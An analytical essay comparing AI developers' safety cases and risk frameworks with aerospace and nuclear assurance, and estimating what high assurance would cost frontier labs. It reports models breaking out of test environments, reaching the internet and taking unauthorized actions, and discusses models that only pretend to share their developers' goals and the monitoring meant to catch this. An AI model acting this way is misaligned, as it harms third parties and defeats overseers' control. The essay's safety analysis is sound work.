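Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, are mainly concerned with the armed forces, which want to use general-purpose models for work such as intelligence and choosing targets. They start from the premise that a system can be safe only for a particular use in a particular setting. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against the requirements for its type; they do not approve vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's performance on puzzles is poor evidence of how it will perform in a command center.

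This is right for the uses they have in mind. A developer might show convincingly that a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, but an officer choosing software to analyze satellite images needs to know how often it mistakes a school for a barracks.

Buhl and colleagues also require a stated setting, but they allow it to be as broad as open-ended use by the public. Such a broad setting can be reasonable for a claim about what a model cannot do. Testers can remove the model's filters and give it good tools and expert help. If it still fails, it will probably fail for someone with less help, whatever the setting. Aircraft engineers reason similarly when they design a wing for the worst gust they expect rather than analyzing each flight separately.

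The argument that a model is safe because it can't do a dangerous task stops working once the model succeeds at the task or someone builds much better tools for the model. The developer then has to argue from the safeguards, which depend on who can use the model and how. The inability argument also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, which can be deadly in one use and harmless in another.

### Meeting a threshold and setting one

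Khlaaf and Myers West also hold that a safety case demonstrates that a system meets a threshold but does not set the threshold. They objected to an earlier Google framework that described using a safety case to set a "robustness target" for safeguards. In their view, the target should come from an analysis of how much risk society will tolerate. If a developer can adjust the target while writing the argument, it can always find one that its model meets.

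They are right about the order, though engineers work out some targets along the way. In many industries, a safety integrity level states how reliable a protective system must be. Level 2 means the system fails between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some accident, and the chance without protection is 1 in 50. The protection must reduce the risk 200-fold, so it can fail at most 1 in 200 of the times it is needed, which puts it in level 2. An AI developer could calculate a target for a filter in the same way and include the calculation in its safety case, but it would first need the regulator to say how much risk is tolerable.

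Google's current wording partly meets the objection because it no longer uses the safety case to set a target. But the company still gives no figure for acceptable risk, so whoever writes the case must persuade reviewers both that the risk is small and that a risk of that size is acceptable. If reviewers decided beforehand how much risk to accept, an impressive argument about safeguards would be less likely to change their standard.

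### Capability tests and hazard analysis

Another premise is that testing what a model can do differs from analyzing hazards. Engineers analyzing hazards look for conditions that could lead to harm in a particular system, including when it works as its designers intended. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that developers use capability tests and red-teaming in place of established methods for finding those conditions.

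Researchers who are much more worried about advanced AI also distinguish capabilities from risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks themselves. A capability score is one input to an estimate of harm.

The Hugging Face breach illustrates the difference. OpenAI's model needed hacking skill, but it also needed a way out of its test environment, and nobody was monitoring the model. A hacking test could have measured only the skill. But OpenAI left the model unmonitored because it underestimated the model's capabilities, so a better capability test might have prevented the breach. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that developers can get useful results by combining capability tests with systematic safety analysis. Their premise supports doing other safety analysis alongside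 capability testing without reducing that testing.

### Who decides what risk is tolerable

The premise with the widest consequences is that the public, through its institutions, should decide how much risk to tolerate. Khlaaf and Myers West take it from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. Starr suggested that nuclear power should expose no one to more risk than people normally accept in daily life, which he put at about 1 death per 10,000 people a year. But he thought that in a democracy, a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk.

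This premise is especially strong for AI because many of the people at risk are not customers. Someone who dies in an AI-assisted attack may never have used a model, so they could not have avoided the risk by choosing not to use one.

It gives developers less guidance about what to do before a public body has set a limit. A company that releases a model has accepted some risk on other people's behalf, whether or not it names a figure. Publishing the figure at least lets people object. Starr's own example also shows that an expert can propose a limit, as long as a public institution is free to reject it. A limit can be democratic without a vote on every number. Regulators, who answer to governments, set aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

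Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the idea that a model is safe enough if it makes no more mistakes than an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. In addition, a thousand analysts with a 1 percent error rate will mostly make different mistakes, while a thousand copies of one model may all misread the same image.

### The objection to speculative risks

Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss as speculative many of the concerns developers raise about autonomous models and extreme harm. They argue that nobody can verify claims about such risks, so these claims do not belong in a safety framework. They also describe AI as a tool for supporting decisions or automating work, rather than a weapon in itself.

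By late 2026, events had weakened this part of their argument. An OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems, and a second had used a configuration error to reach the internet. An Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions during a government test. OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical for its hacking ability. Safety engineers would record events like these as incidents or near misses and look for their causes. Models acting outside their limits and models capable of serious cyberattacks are now documented hazards.

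The incidents are much weaker evidence about human extinction, since none of them killed anyone or came close to a permanent loss of control. But engineers can analyze kinds of accidents that have never happened. Thiokol's engineers were right to worry about a launch near freezing, although no one had tried one.

Their complaint about vague claims is still valid. They cite a developer's proposed claim that models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", which neither defines catastrophe nor gives a probability. The incidents make it easier to write better claims. For example, a developer could argue that a model in training cannot connect to any address outside an approved list, and other people could test whether that was true.

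They are also too quick to treat concern about extreme risks as a way to speed up military adoption. Competition has weakened some safeguards, such as Anthropic's unconditional pause commitment, which the company ended. But some of the employees who told Axios that internal models were difficult to control wanted their companies to stop training new ones.

### Rebuilding the case from the start of development

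Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, agree that AI developers' safety cases have moved too far from established practice, but they want to repair them. They reviewed the main proposals, including the one from Buhl and colleagues. Many of these justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues reply that this precedent supports using safety cases for AI only if some of the methods carry over too.

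One criticism of AI safety cases is that developers often start building them when the model is nearly finished. They test the model, find no serious problem and conclude that it is safe to release. But an aircraft engine is safe because its designers reduced the chance of failure at every stage, and firing birds into a finished engine is only one check on their work. An equivalent safety case for AI would cover decisions about training data and methods, tests before release, and monitoring until the developer retires the model.

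They also found a missing step in one published template. It used test results as direct support for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no explanation of why those results were enough.

Feakins and colleagues recommend a process close to that of MIL-STD-882, in which developers remove or reduce each hazard and a named owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Their worked example involves chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer can't remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds a method that makes the model reason about safety before answering. The owner must also consider side effects. For example, training on human preferences can make a model more inclined to flatter its users, which is another risk to accept or reduce.

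They then outlined a sample safety case for two hazards, dangerous weapons knowledge and models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. For each hazard, the argument covers development, release and the period afterward. This is a clear improvement on a single set of tests before release, but it is only an outline, and its evidence comes from published research on various systems instead of one model's records. Its main claim is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, without specifying a particular use or a tolerable probability.

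A disaster that could end civilization seems infinitely severe, so even a tiny chance of one appears unacceptable. For such risks, Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator may stop adding protection when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate, so someone still has to decide what probability is acceptable.

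Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases for frontier AI harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The Nimrod safety case supports his worry, since people who set out to show that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Who is right about a particular company may depend on whether it ever lets unfavorable evidence stop a release.

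### Searching for hazards with STPA

A safety case can cover only the hazards that someone has thought of. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that developers' frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but do not describe a systematic way to find hazards. The paper tries one from aerospace and other high-risk industries, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

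Analysts using STPA first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe. An order to shut down a misbehaving model, for example, could fail to come, stop the wrong model, come too late or last for the wrong length of time. Finally, they ask why each of these failures might happen.

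Mylius applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company. He found human and organizational causes as well as technical ones, such as a software bug. Staff under pressure to finish important research might delay a shutdown, and the security team might lack the authority to insist. Such failures can happen without any component breaking, as on the call before the Challenger launch.

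The study shows that STPA can find causes that a safety case leaves out. But Mylius analyzed a hypothetical system, and the original sketch was never meant to be complete, so the study doesn't establish how much safer STPA would make a developer. He also didn't have a second team analyze the same system by another method, and he acknowledges that other systematic approaches might find the same problems. He therefore recommends a small trial on one threat, in which the company compares the results with its existing analysis and records the cost.

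In a trial of the method on ordinary software at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Those incidents concerned the reliability of Google's services, so the trial is better evidence that the method is practical than that it would prevent an AI disaster.

### Adding numbers with a risk model

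STPA gives a developer a list of ways things could go wrong but no estimate of how likely they are. Touzet and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, want developers to add that estimate. They define risk modeling as two connected tasks: tracing the steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating the likelihood and severity of that harm.

Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace risk modeling. Its writer looks for enough evidence to support a claim, while a risk modeler tries to trace every important path to harm. Anyone modeling a fire in the Nimrod's bay, for example, would have had to ask where the fuel could come from. Safety case writers also replace claims they cannot test with related ones they can, such as using a model's exam results to judge how much it would help with a real attack. This may be unavoidable, but it leaves out part of the path to harm. Touzet and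 colleagues want the risk model to supply evidence for the safety case.

A developer could also pass or fail a risk limit by choosing how to average expert estimates. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, and the regulator's limit is 1 in 1,000. An ordinary average of the two is about 1 in 200, which is over the limit. A geometric average, which people often use when estimates differ by large factors, is about 1 in 3,200, which is under it. Touzet and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty, and the most detailed approach they describe shows decision-makers how far the experts' estimates differ.

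Touzet and colleagues also compared risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine estimates of probability with requirements that do not depend on them. In aviation, for example, designers may not let any single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely they think that failure is. The researchers found that similar guarantees are difficult for AI because developers do not design a model's internal workings piece by piece. They call for research into provably safe AI systems.

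Under the arrangement they propose, developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. This would satisfy Khlaaf and Myers West's demand that developers not choose their own limits. It would not solve the data shortage, and a regulator could still receive a precise number based mostly on opinion. But the regulator could see which step the number depended on most and ask for better evidence for that step.

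### When a changed meaning misleads

Engineering terms often change when they move to a new field, and AI developers have good reasons to change what "safety case" means. They have to consider attackers who adapt, models that may recognize a test, and abilities that improve after release. One reasonable adaptation is an argument that a model cannot do something dangerous, with an expiry date and a list of the tools used in testing. A qualitative limit can also be reasonable when nobody can estimate a probability, provided someone sets it before seeing the results.

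Whether the term "safety case" misleads depends on how the person approving the system will understand it. Suppose a defense official who has worked with aircraft safety cases receives one for an AI model. The official will probably assume that it covers the armed forces' intended use, that someone searched systematically for hazards, and that the risk is below a limit set by someone other than the developer. If the document concerns only the public's ability to misuse a chatbot, the official could approve a targeting system based on an argument about something else. This could happen even if everything in the document is true, so Khlaaf and Myers West are right to worry about it.

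The same document would be less misleading inside Google, where reviewers can know what the company's framework requires and what the safety case leaves out. Readers are more likely to be misled when a company uses the term "safety case" with customers, regulators or the public without explaining these things. A developer can reduce that risk by stating the use, the limit and who chose it, the hazards it did not examine, and the most serious defeater it could not answer. A developer that has only test results should describe them as test results, not as a safety case.

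A correct definition of a safety case would not have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, because QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports. At the handover, 40 percent of the hazards were still open. Whoever signs for an AI system can start by asking what share of its hazards are still open.

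## What aerospace-grade assurance costs and whether AI developers could pay for it

High assurance is expensive, but the largest AI developers now spend so much that they could afford a lot of it. What NASA spent on the Space Shuttle's software would be a minor expense for them, as would a mathematical proof that the core of an operating system works correctly. Besides the cost, assurance work would delay a developer while its rivals continue development, and no method exists for establishing that a frontier model is safe.

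### The shuttle's software budget

*They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) reported that 260 people looked after the shuttle's primary flight software on a budget of $35 million a year. The software had about 420,000 lines of code.

Much of the work was deciding exactly what the code should do. The specifications filled 40,000 pages, or about one page for every ten lines of code. A change that let the shuttle navigate by GPS affected 6,366 lines and needed 2,500 pages of specifications. Programmers and testers had separate bosses, and the group kept a record of every error from almost 20 years, including how it had slipped past each check. When a rounding error froze the robot arm during crew training, engineers searched the rest of the program for the same flaw. They found eight similar calculations, one of which could have cut off communications with the ground.

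The last 11 versions of the program had a total of 17 errors, while Fishman thought commercial software of similar complexity would have 5,000. His description of the software as "bug-free" was too generous. The blog Mythical Man-Month in Spaceage (2014) quotes Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer, calling such claims untrue. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) reported that the software still had more than 300 undiscovered errors at the time of the Challenger accident. One of them, present on at least 24 flights, would have cut off fuel to the shuttle's steering jets if several engines had failed within a particular window of about 1.5 seconds. Switching to the backup software would not have helped.

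Near the end of the program, NASA estimated a 1 in 4,400 chance that a software error would destroy the shuttle during ascent, compared with a 1 in 90 chance of losing it from any cause. Software therefore accounted for about 2 percent of the estimated risk. That is a good result, but the estimated chance of a fatal software error was still far higher than one in a billion.

The cost is less certain than Fishman's figure suggests. In 1993 the National Academies put the cost of all development and checking of the shuttle's software at about $100 million a year, probably because they counted more than one contractor's team. *Space Shuttle*, a report by Congress's auditors, put the cost at more than $324 million over about a decade, which is closer to Fishman's figure. The number of lines also depends on what one includes. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) counted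 about 2 million, most of them in supporting programs on the ground. Depending on the budget and line count used, the annual cost was between $18 and $238 per line.

### What certification adds

Most cost estimates for DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, come from companies that sell related services. Hilderman's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* estimates that the standard adds 25 to 40 percent to the initial cost of software. His company, AFuzion, sells training and advice on the standard, so he has an interest in making it look affordable.

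His more detailed figures are higher. He estimates that level D software costs 15 percent more than good commercial software and that level C costs 35 percent more than level D, or about 55 percent more than commercial software. He thinks levels B and A add relatively little cost, because tests based on detailed requirements already cover most of the code. In his view, the main extra expense of a level A system is duplicate hardware.

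Aviation Today's *DO-178C* cites a software vendor's figure that writing the code and compiling the evidence can cost about $100 per line. One level A flight-control program, finished in 2017, had 170,000 lines and took about 270,000 hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $160 per line.

### Proving a kernel correct

A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs may read, change or run. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a proof that the code of a kernel called seL4 does what its specification requires. The proof covers every possible input, as long as its assumptions hold, while a test covers only the cases someone tries.

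*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took another 20.5. Nine of those went into tools and methods that other projects could use. The total cost was $362 per line for roughly 8,700 lines. The team expected that repeating the work for a new kernel would take 8 person-years and cost $127 per line.

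The proof exposed 144 defects in the code, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and an early version for another type of processor. But it does not rule out every kind of failure. For example, one program might still obtain another's secret data by measuring how long operations take.

Dividing each cost by the number of lines gives a rough common scale, in the prices of the time:

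| Software | Cost per line | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle flight software | $18 to $238 every year | Which staff and which code to count |
| Certified avionics code | About $100 | One vendor's figure, for some projects |
| Level A flight controls | About $160 | Assumed hourly rate |
| seL4 with its proof | $362, or $127 if repeated | The lower figure is a forecast |
| High-level security certification | $1,000 | Industry rule of thumb |

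The last row is for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. Klein and colleagues point out that this level gives less assurance than their proof. The shuttle figure is what NASA paid each year to test and change an existing program, while the other figures are mainly for creating something new.

### What AI developers spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of up to $740 billion for 2026, according to company figures that Fortune reported in October. Not all of it is for AI. Anthropic's public offering in November raised about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. Before the offering, the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

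The larger estimate of the shuttle software's cost is about $230 million a year in today's dollars. The four companies plan to spend that much about every three hours.

Developers' spending on safety is much harder to determine. Companies have no common definition of safety spending, and some safety work also improves the product, such as training a model to be honest about its mistakes. Pledges can also be poor evidence of spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

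The most specific figure available is a different 20 percent, from OpenAI's August 2026 announcement. OpenAI estimated that expanded monitoring requires compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", though the share varies widely between kinds of work. Inference means running a model to produce output, which also happens during reinforcement learning. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that are more thorough but use more compute.

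The 20 percent is measured against the computing used by the monitored work, not OpenAI's total computing. If the monitored work used 30 percent of a company's computing, for example, monitoring it would add 6 percent to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the figure reflects internal research. It is therefore of little use for estimating how much computing it would take to monitor customers' conversations. The monitoring may also miss some bad behavior, and how often it does so is unknown.

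### What 5 percent would buy

Suppose a developer spends $50 billion a year and sets aside 5 percent, or $2.5 billion, for assurance. Assume that the prices above still apply to much larger projects and that the developer can hire enough skilled people. It could spend the whole amount on any one of these:

| Purchase | Assumed price | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software operations like the shuttle's | $230 million a year each | About 11 |
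| New level A code | $160 per line | About 16 million lines |
| New code with a proof like seL4's | $362 per line | About 7 million lines |
| Specialist staff | $500,000 a year each | 5,000 people |
| Monitoring at OpenAI's rate | 20 percent of the computing watched | $12.5 billion of computing |

The figure for proved code is probably the least realistic. Seven million lines in one system would be harder to prove than 800 separate kernels, because its parts would interact. Few people have done this kind of work, and a developer that suddenly tried to hire thousands of them would push up the price.

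But a developer would not need to prove that much code. If the barrier between its models and the internet contained a million lines, the developer could build it to level A for about $160 million. A proof like seL4's would raise the price to about $360 million, or less than 15 percent of the assurance budget. A large developer can afford this, and it might be worth the money given OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

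A company that spends $1 billion a year would find it much harder to pay for this assurance. Five percent of its spending would be $50 million, enough for about 300,000 lines of code at level A. Expensive assurance therefore favors large developers unless smaller ones can share tools or rent secure systems that someone else has already checked.

Even an organization that can afford assurance may not want to pay for it. In the early 1990s NASA planned to stop funding an independent check of the shuttle's software. The check cost $3.2 million a year, about 3 percent of the $100 million total. Several investigations had recommended this kind of oversight after the Challenger accident, but the program's managers argued that it did not reduce risk enough to justify the expense. The National Academies disagreed, and NASA kept the check.

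### The cost of waiting

A typical change to the space shuttle's software went through about nine months of simulator tests and another six in a NASA laboratory, according to SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross*. At the rate METR reported in November, the time horizons of AI models grow about 18-fold in 15 months. A developer that held back every new model for 15 months would release models far behind its competitors'.

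Schedules for certified software can also slip. The team behind the level A flight controls planned for 31 months and took 54. The seL4 team had to update its proof whenever the code changed. A small optimization that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Several major features took a few person-months to design and program, then 1.5 to 2 person-years to prove correct.

Some of this time is due to a shortage of equipment. Before the first shuttle flight, Orr had to run an 18-hour test on a computer that he could use for only three hours each weekend, so one run took six or seven weeks. With better equipment, he could have finished it in a day. AI developers can run many automated tests at once if they buy enough computing. But they can't speed up a laboratory trial with human volunteers in the same way, or learn in a week how a safeguard holds up over a year.

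A developer can avoid part of the delay by applying the slowest methods to components that rarely change. It might replace its model every few months but keep the same small program that decides which internet addresses the model can reach. Engineers could spend a year proving that program correct without delaying each new model, although they would have to finish the proof before relying on the program.

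Delays that affect the model itself are harder for one company to accept. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing for its public offering to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals unless it can use AI to help build better AI. Investors who believe this may see a long delay as a greater threat to the company than a large bill for assurance.

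### Who paid in aerospace

NASA paid for the shuttle's software with public money. It had one program for one kind of spacecraft, and no competing shuttle operator could take its customers by testing less. Fishman wrote that money was "not the critical constraint", since $35 million was a tiny part of NASA's budget. The seL4 team also had public support, through NICTA, an Australian research center.

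In commercial aviation, manufacturers pay for certification and recover the cost from airlines, which recover it from passengers. If certifying a flight-control program costs $27 million and the manufacturer sells 500 aircraft, the cost is $54,000 per aircraft, a small part of an airliner's price. Competing manufacturers, including foreign ones that want to sell to US airlines, have to meet the same requirements, so none can offer a cheaper aircraft by skipping the work.

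A survey for the FAA suggests that companies' spending on assurance depends heavily on what the rule requires. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports answers from 300 people in the industry. About three-quarters of those with experience of level A software called the cost of the special coverage test required at that level substantial or nearly prohibitive. Sixty-one percent said their companies would put substantially less time and money into the test if the rule did not require it, and another 10 percent said they would put in none.

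Most respondents said their companies would keep up other safety work even if it weren't required. About two-thirds said they would do the same or almost as much to trace requirements through to code and tests, and nearly three-quarters said so about quality assurance. A rule therefore matters most for checks that are expensive and seldom seem to help. Most people who had used the level A test said it rarely or never found errors, but 21 said it had found safety-critical ones. The sample was not random, and the answers were opinions rather than audited costs, but they fit the incentives, since the company pays for every test and passengers benefit most from the rare error it finds.

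The same reasoning supports common rules for AI. If every developer had to monitor its riskiest training runs, each would lose some computing power, but none would fall behind for that reason alone. Developers could also pass the cost on to users. With 500 million users, the $2.5 billion budget would come to $5 per user each year. A rule that covered only some developers would be less fair and less effective, because customers could switch to developers it didn't cover.

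Requiring particular checks would be better than requiring a share of spending. A company told to spend 5 percent on safety could count work it was already doing, such as customer support or ordinary security. DO-178C's objectives are harder to meet by relabeling existing work, because an approving official can ask for evidence that the developer has met each one. Governments could also pay for shared tools, as the public did for much of seL4, so that smaller companies would not each have to develop their own.

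### Cheaper proofs and the missing specification

AI may already be lowering the price of assurance for ordinary software. Models write large amounts of code, and they can also write proofs for a computer to check. The checking program rejects any step that does not follow from the earlier ones, so a developer who trusts the checker doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

The seL4 team was trying to lower the cost of verified code before models could do this. microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the project, described the goal as verified code that costs no more than ordinary code. It put the cost of a comparable kernel without a proof at one-third to one-half of seL4's.

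As a rough illustration, a team repeating the seL4 work would spend about 2 person-years on the kernel and 6 on the proof. If AI did nine-tenths of the proof at negligible cost, the total would fall from 8 person-years to 2.6, and the cost per line from $127 to about $41. That would be less than half the vendor's figure for certified avionics code. The real saving could be smaller, because engineers would still have to organize the work and deal with proofs that fail.

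AI developers would also have to make sure they were proving the right thing. Writing seL4's main specification took only about four person-months, but a mistake in it could have made years of proof worthless. As AI reduces the work of writing code and proofs, more of the remaining work will be deciding what the software should do and checking that the specification matches. If a model writes the specification too, a person still has to compare it with what people want.

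Specifying correct behavior is manageable for a kernel, whose job is narrow. A specification can state that a program without permission must not change another program's memory, and every term in that sentence has an exact meaning inside the computer. It is harder to specify that an AI model must not help anyone make a biological weapon, because whether an answer helps depends on what the person already knows, what equipment they have and what they intend to do. The same explanation of how a virus spreads might help a nurse, a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

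A developer could replace that requirement with one that is easier to prove, such as never printing any word on a list. But an attacker could use other words, and a doctor might need the banned ones. Like the A320's spoiler software at Warsaw, such a filter could meet its requirement and still do the wrong thing. Even if the requirement were well defined, frontier models are far too large for current methods to prove that they meet it.

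More money could pay for research on both problems, and the seL4 team's nine person-years on tools and methods show that such research can make later work cheaper. But that team already knew what it wanted to prove about a kernel. Nobody can yet state the equivalent theorem for a frontier model, so a developer can't yet pay someone to prove it.
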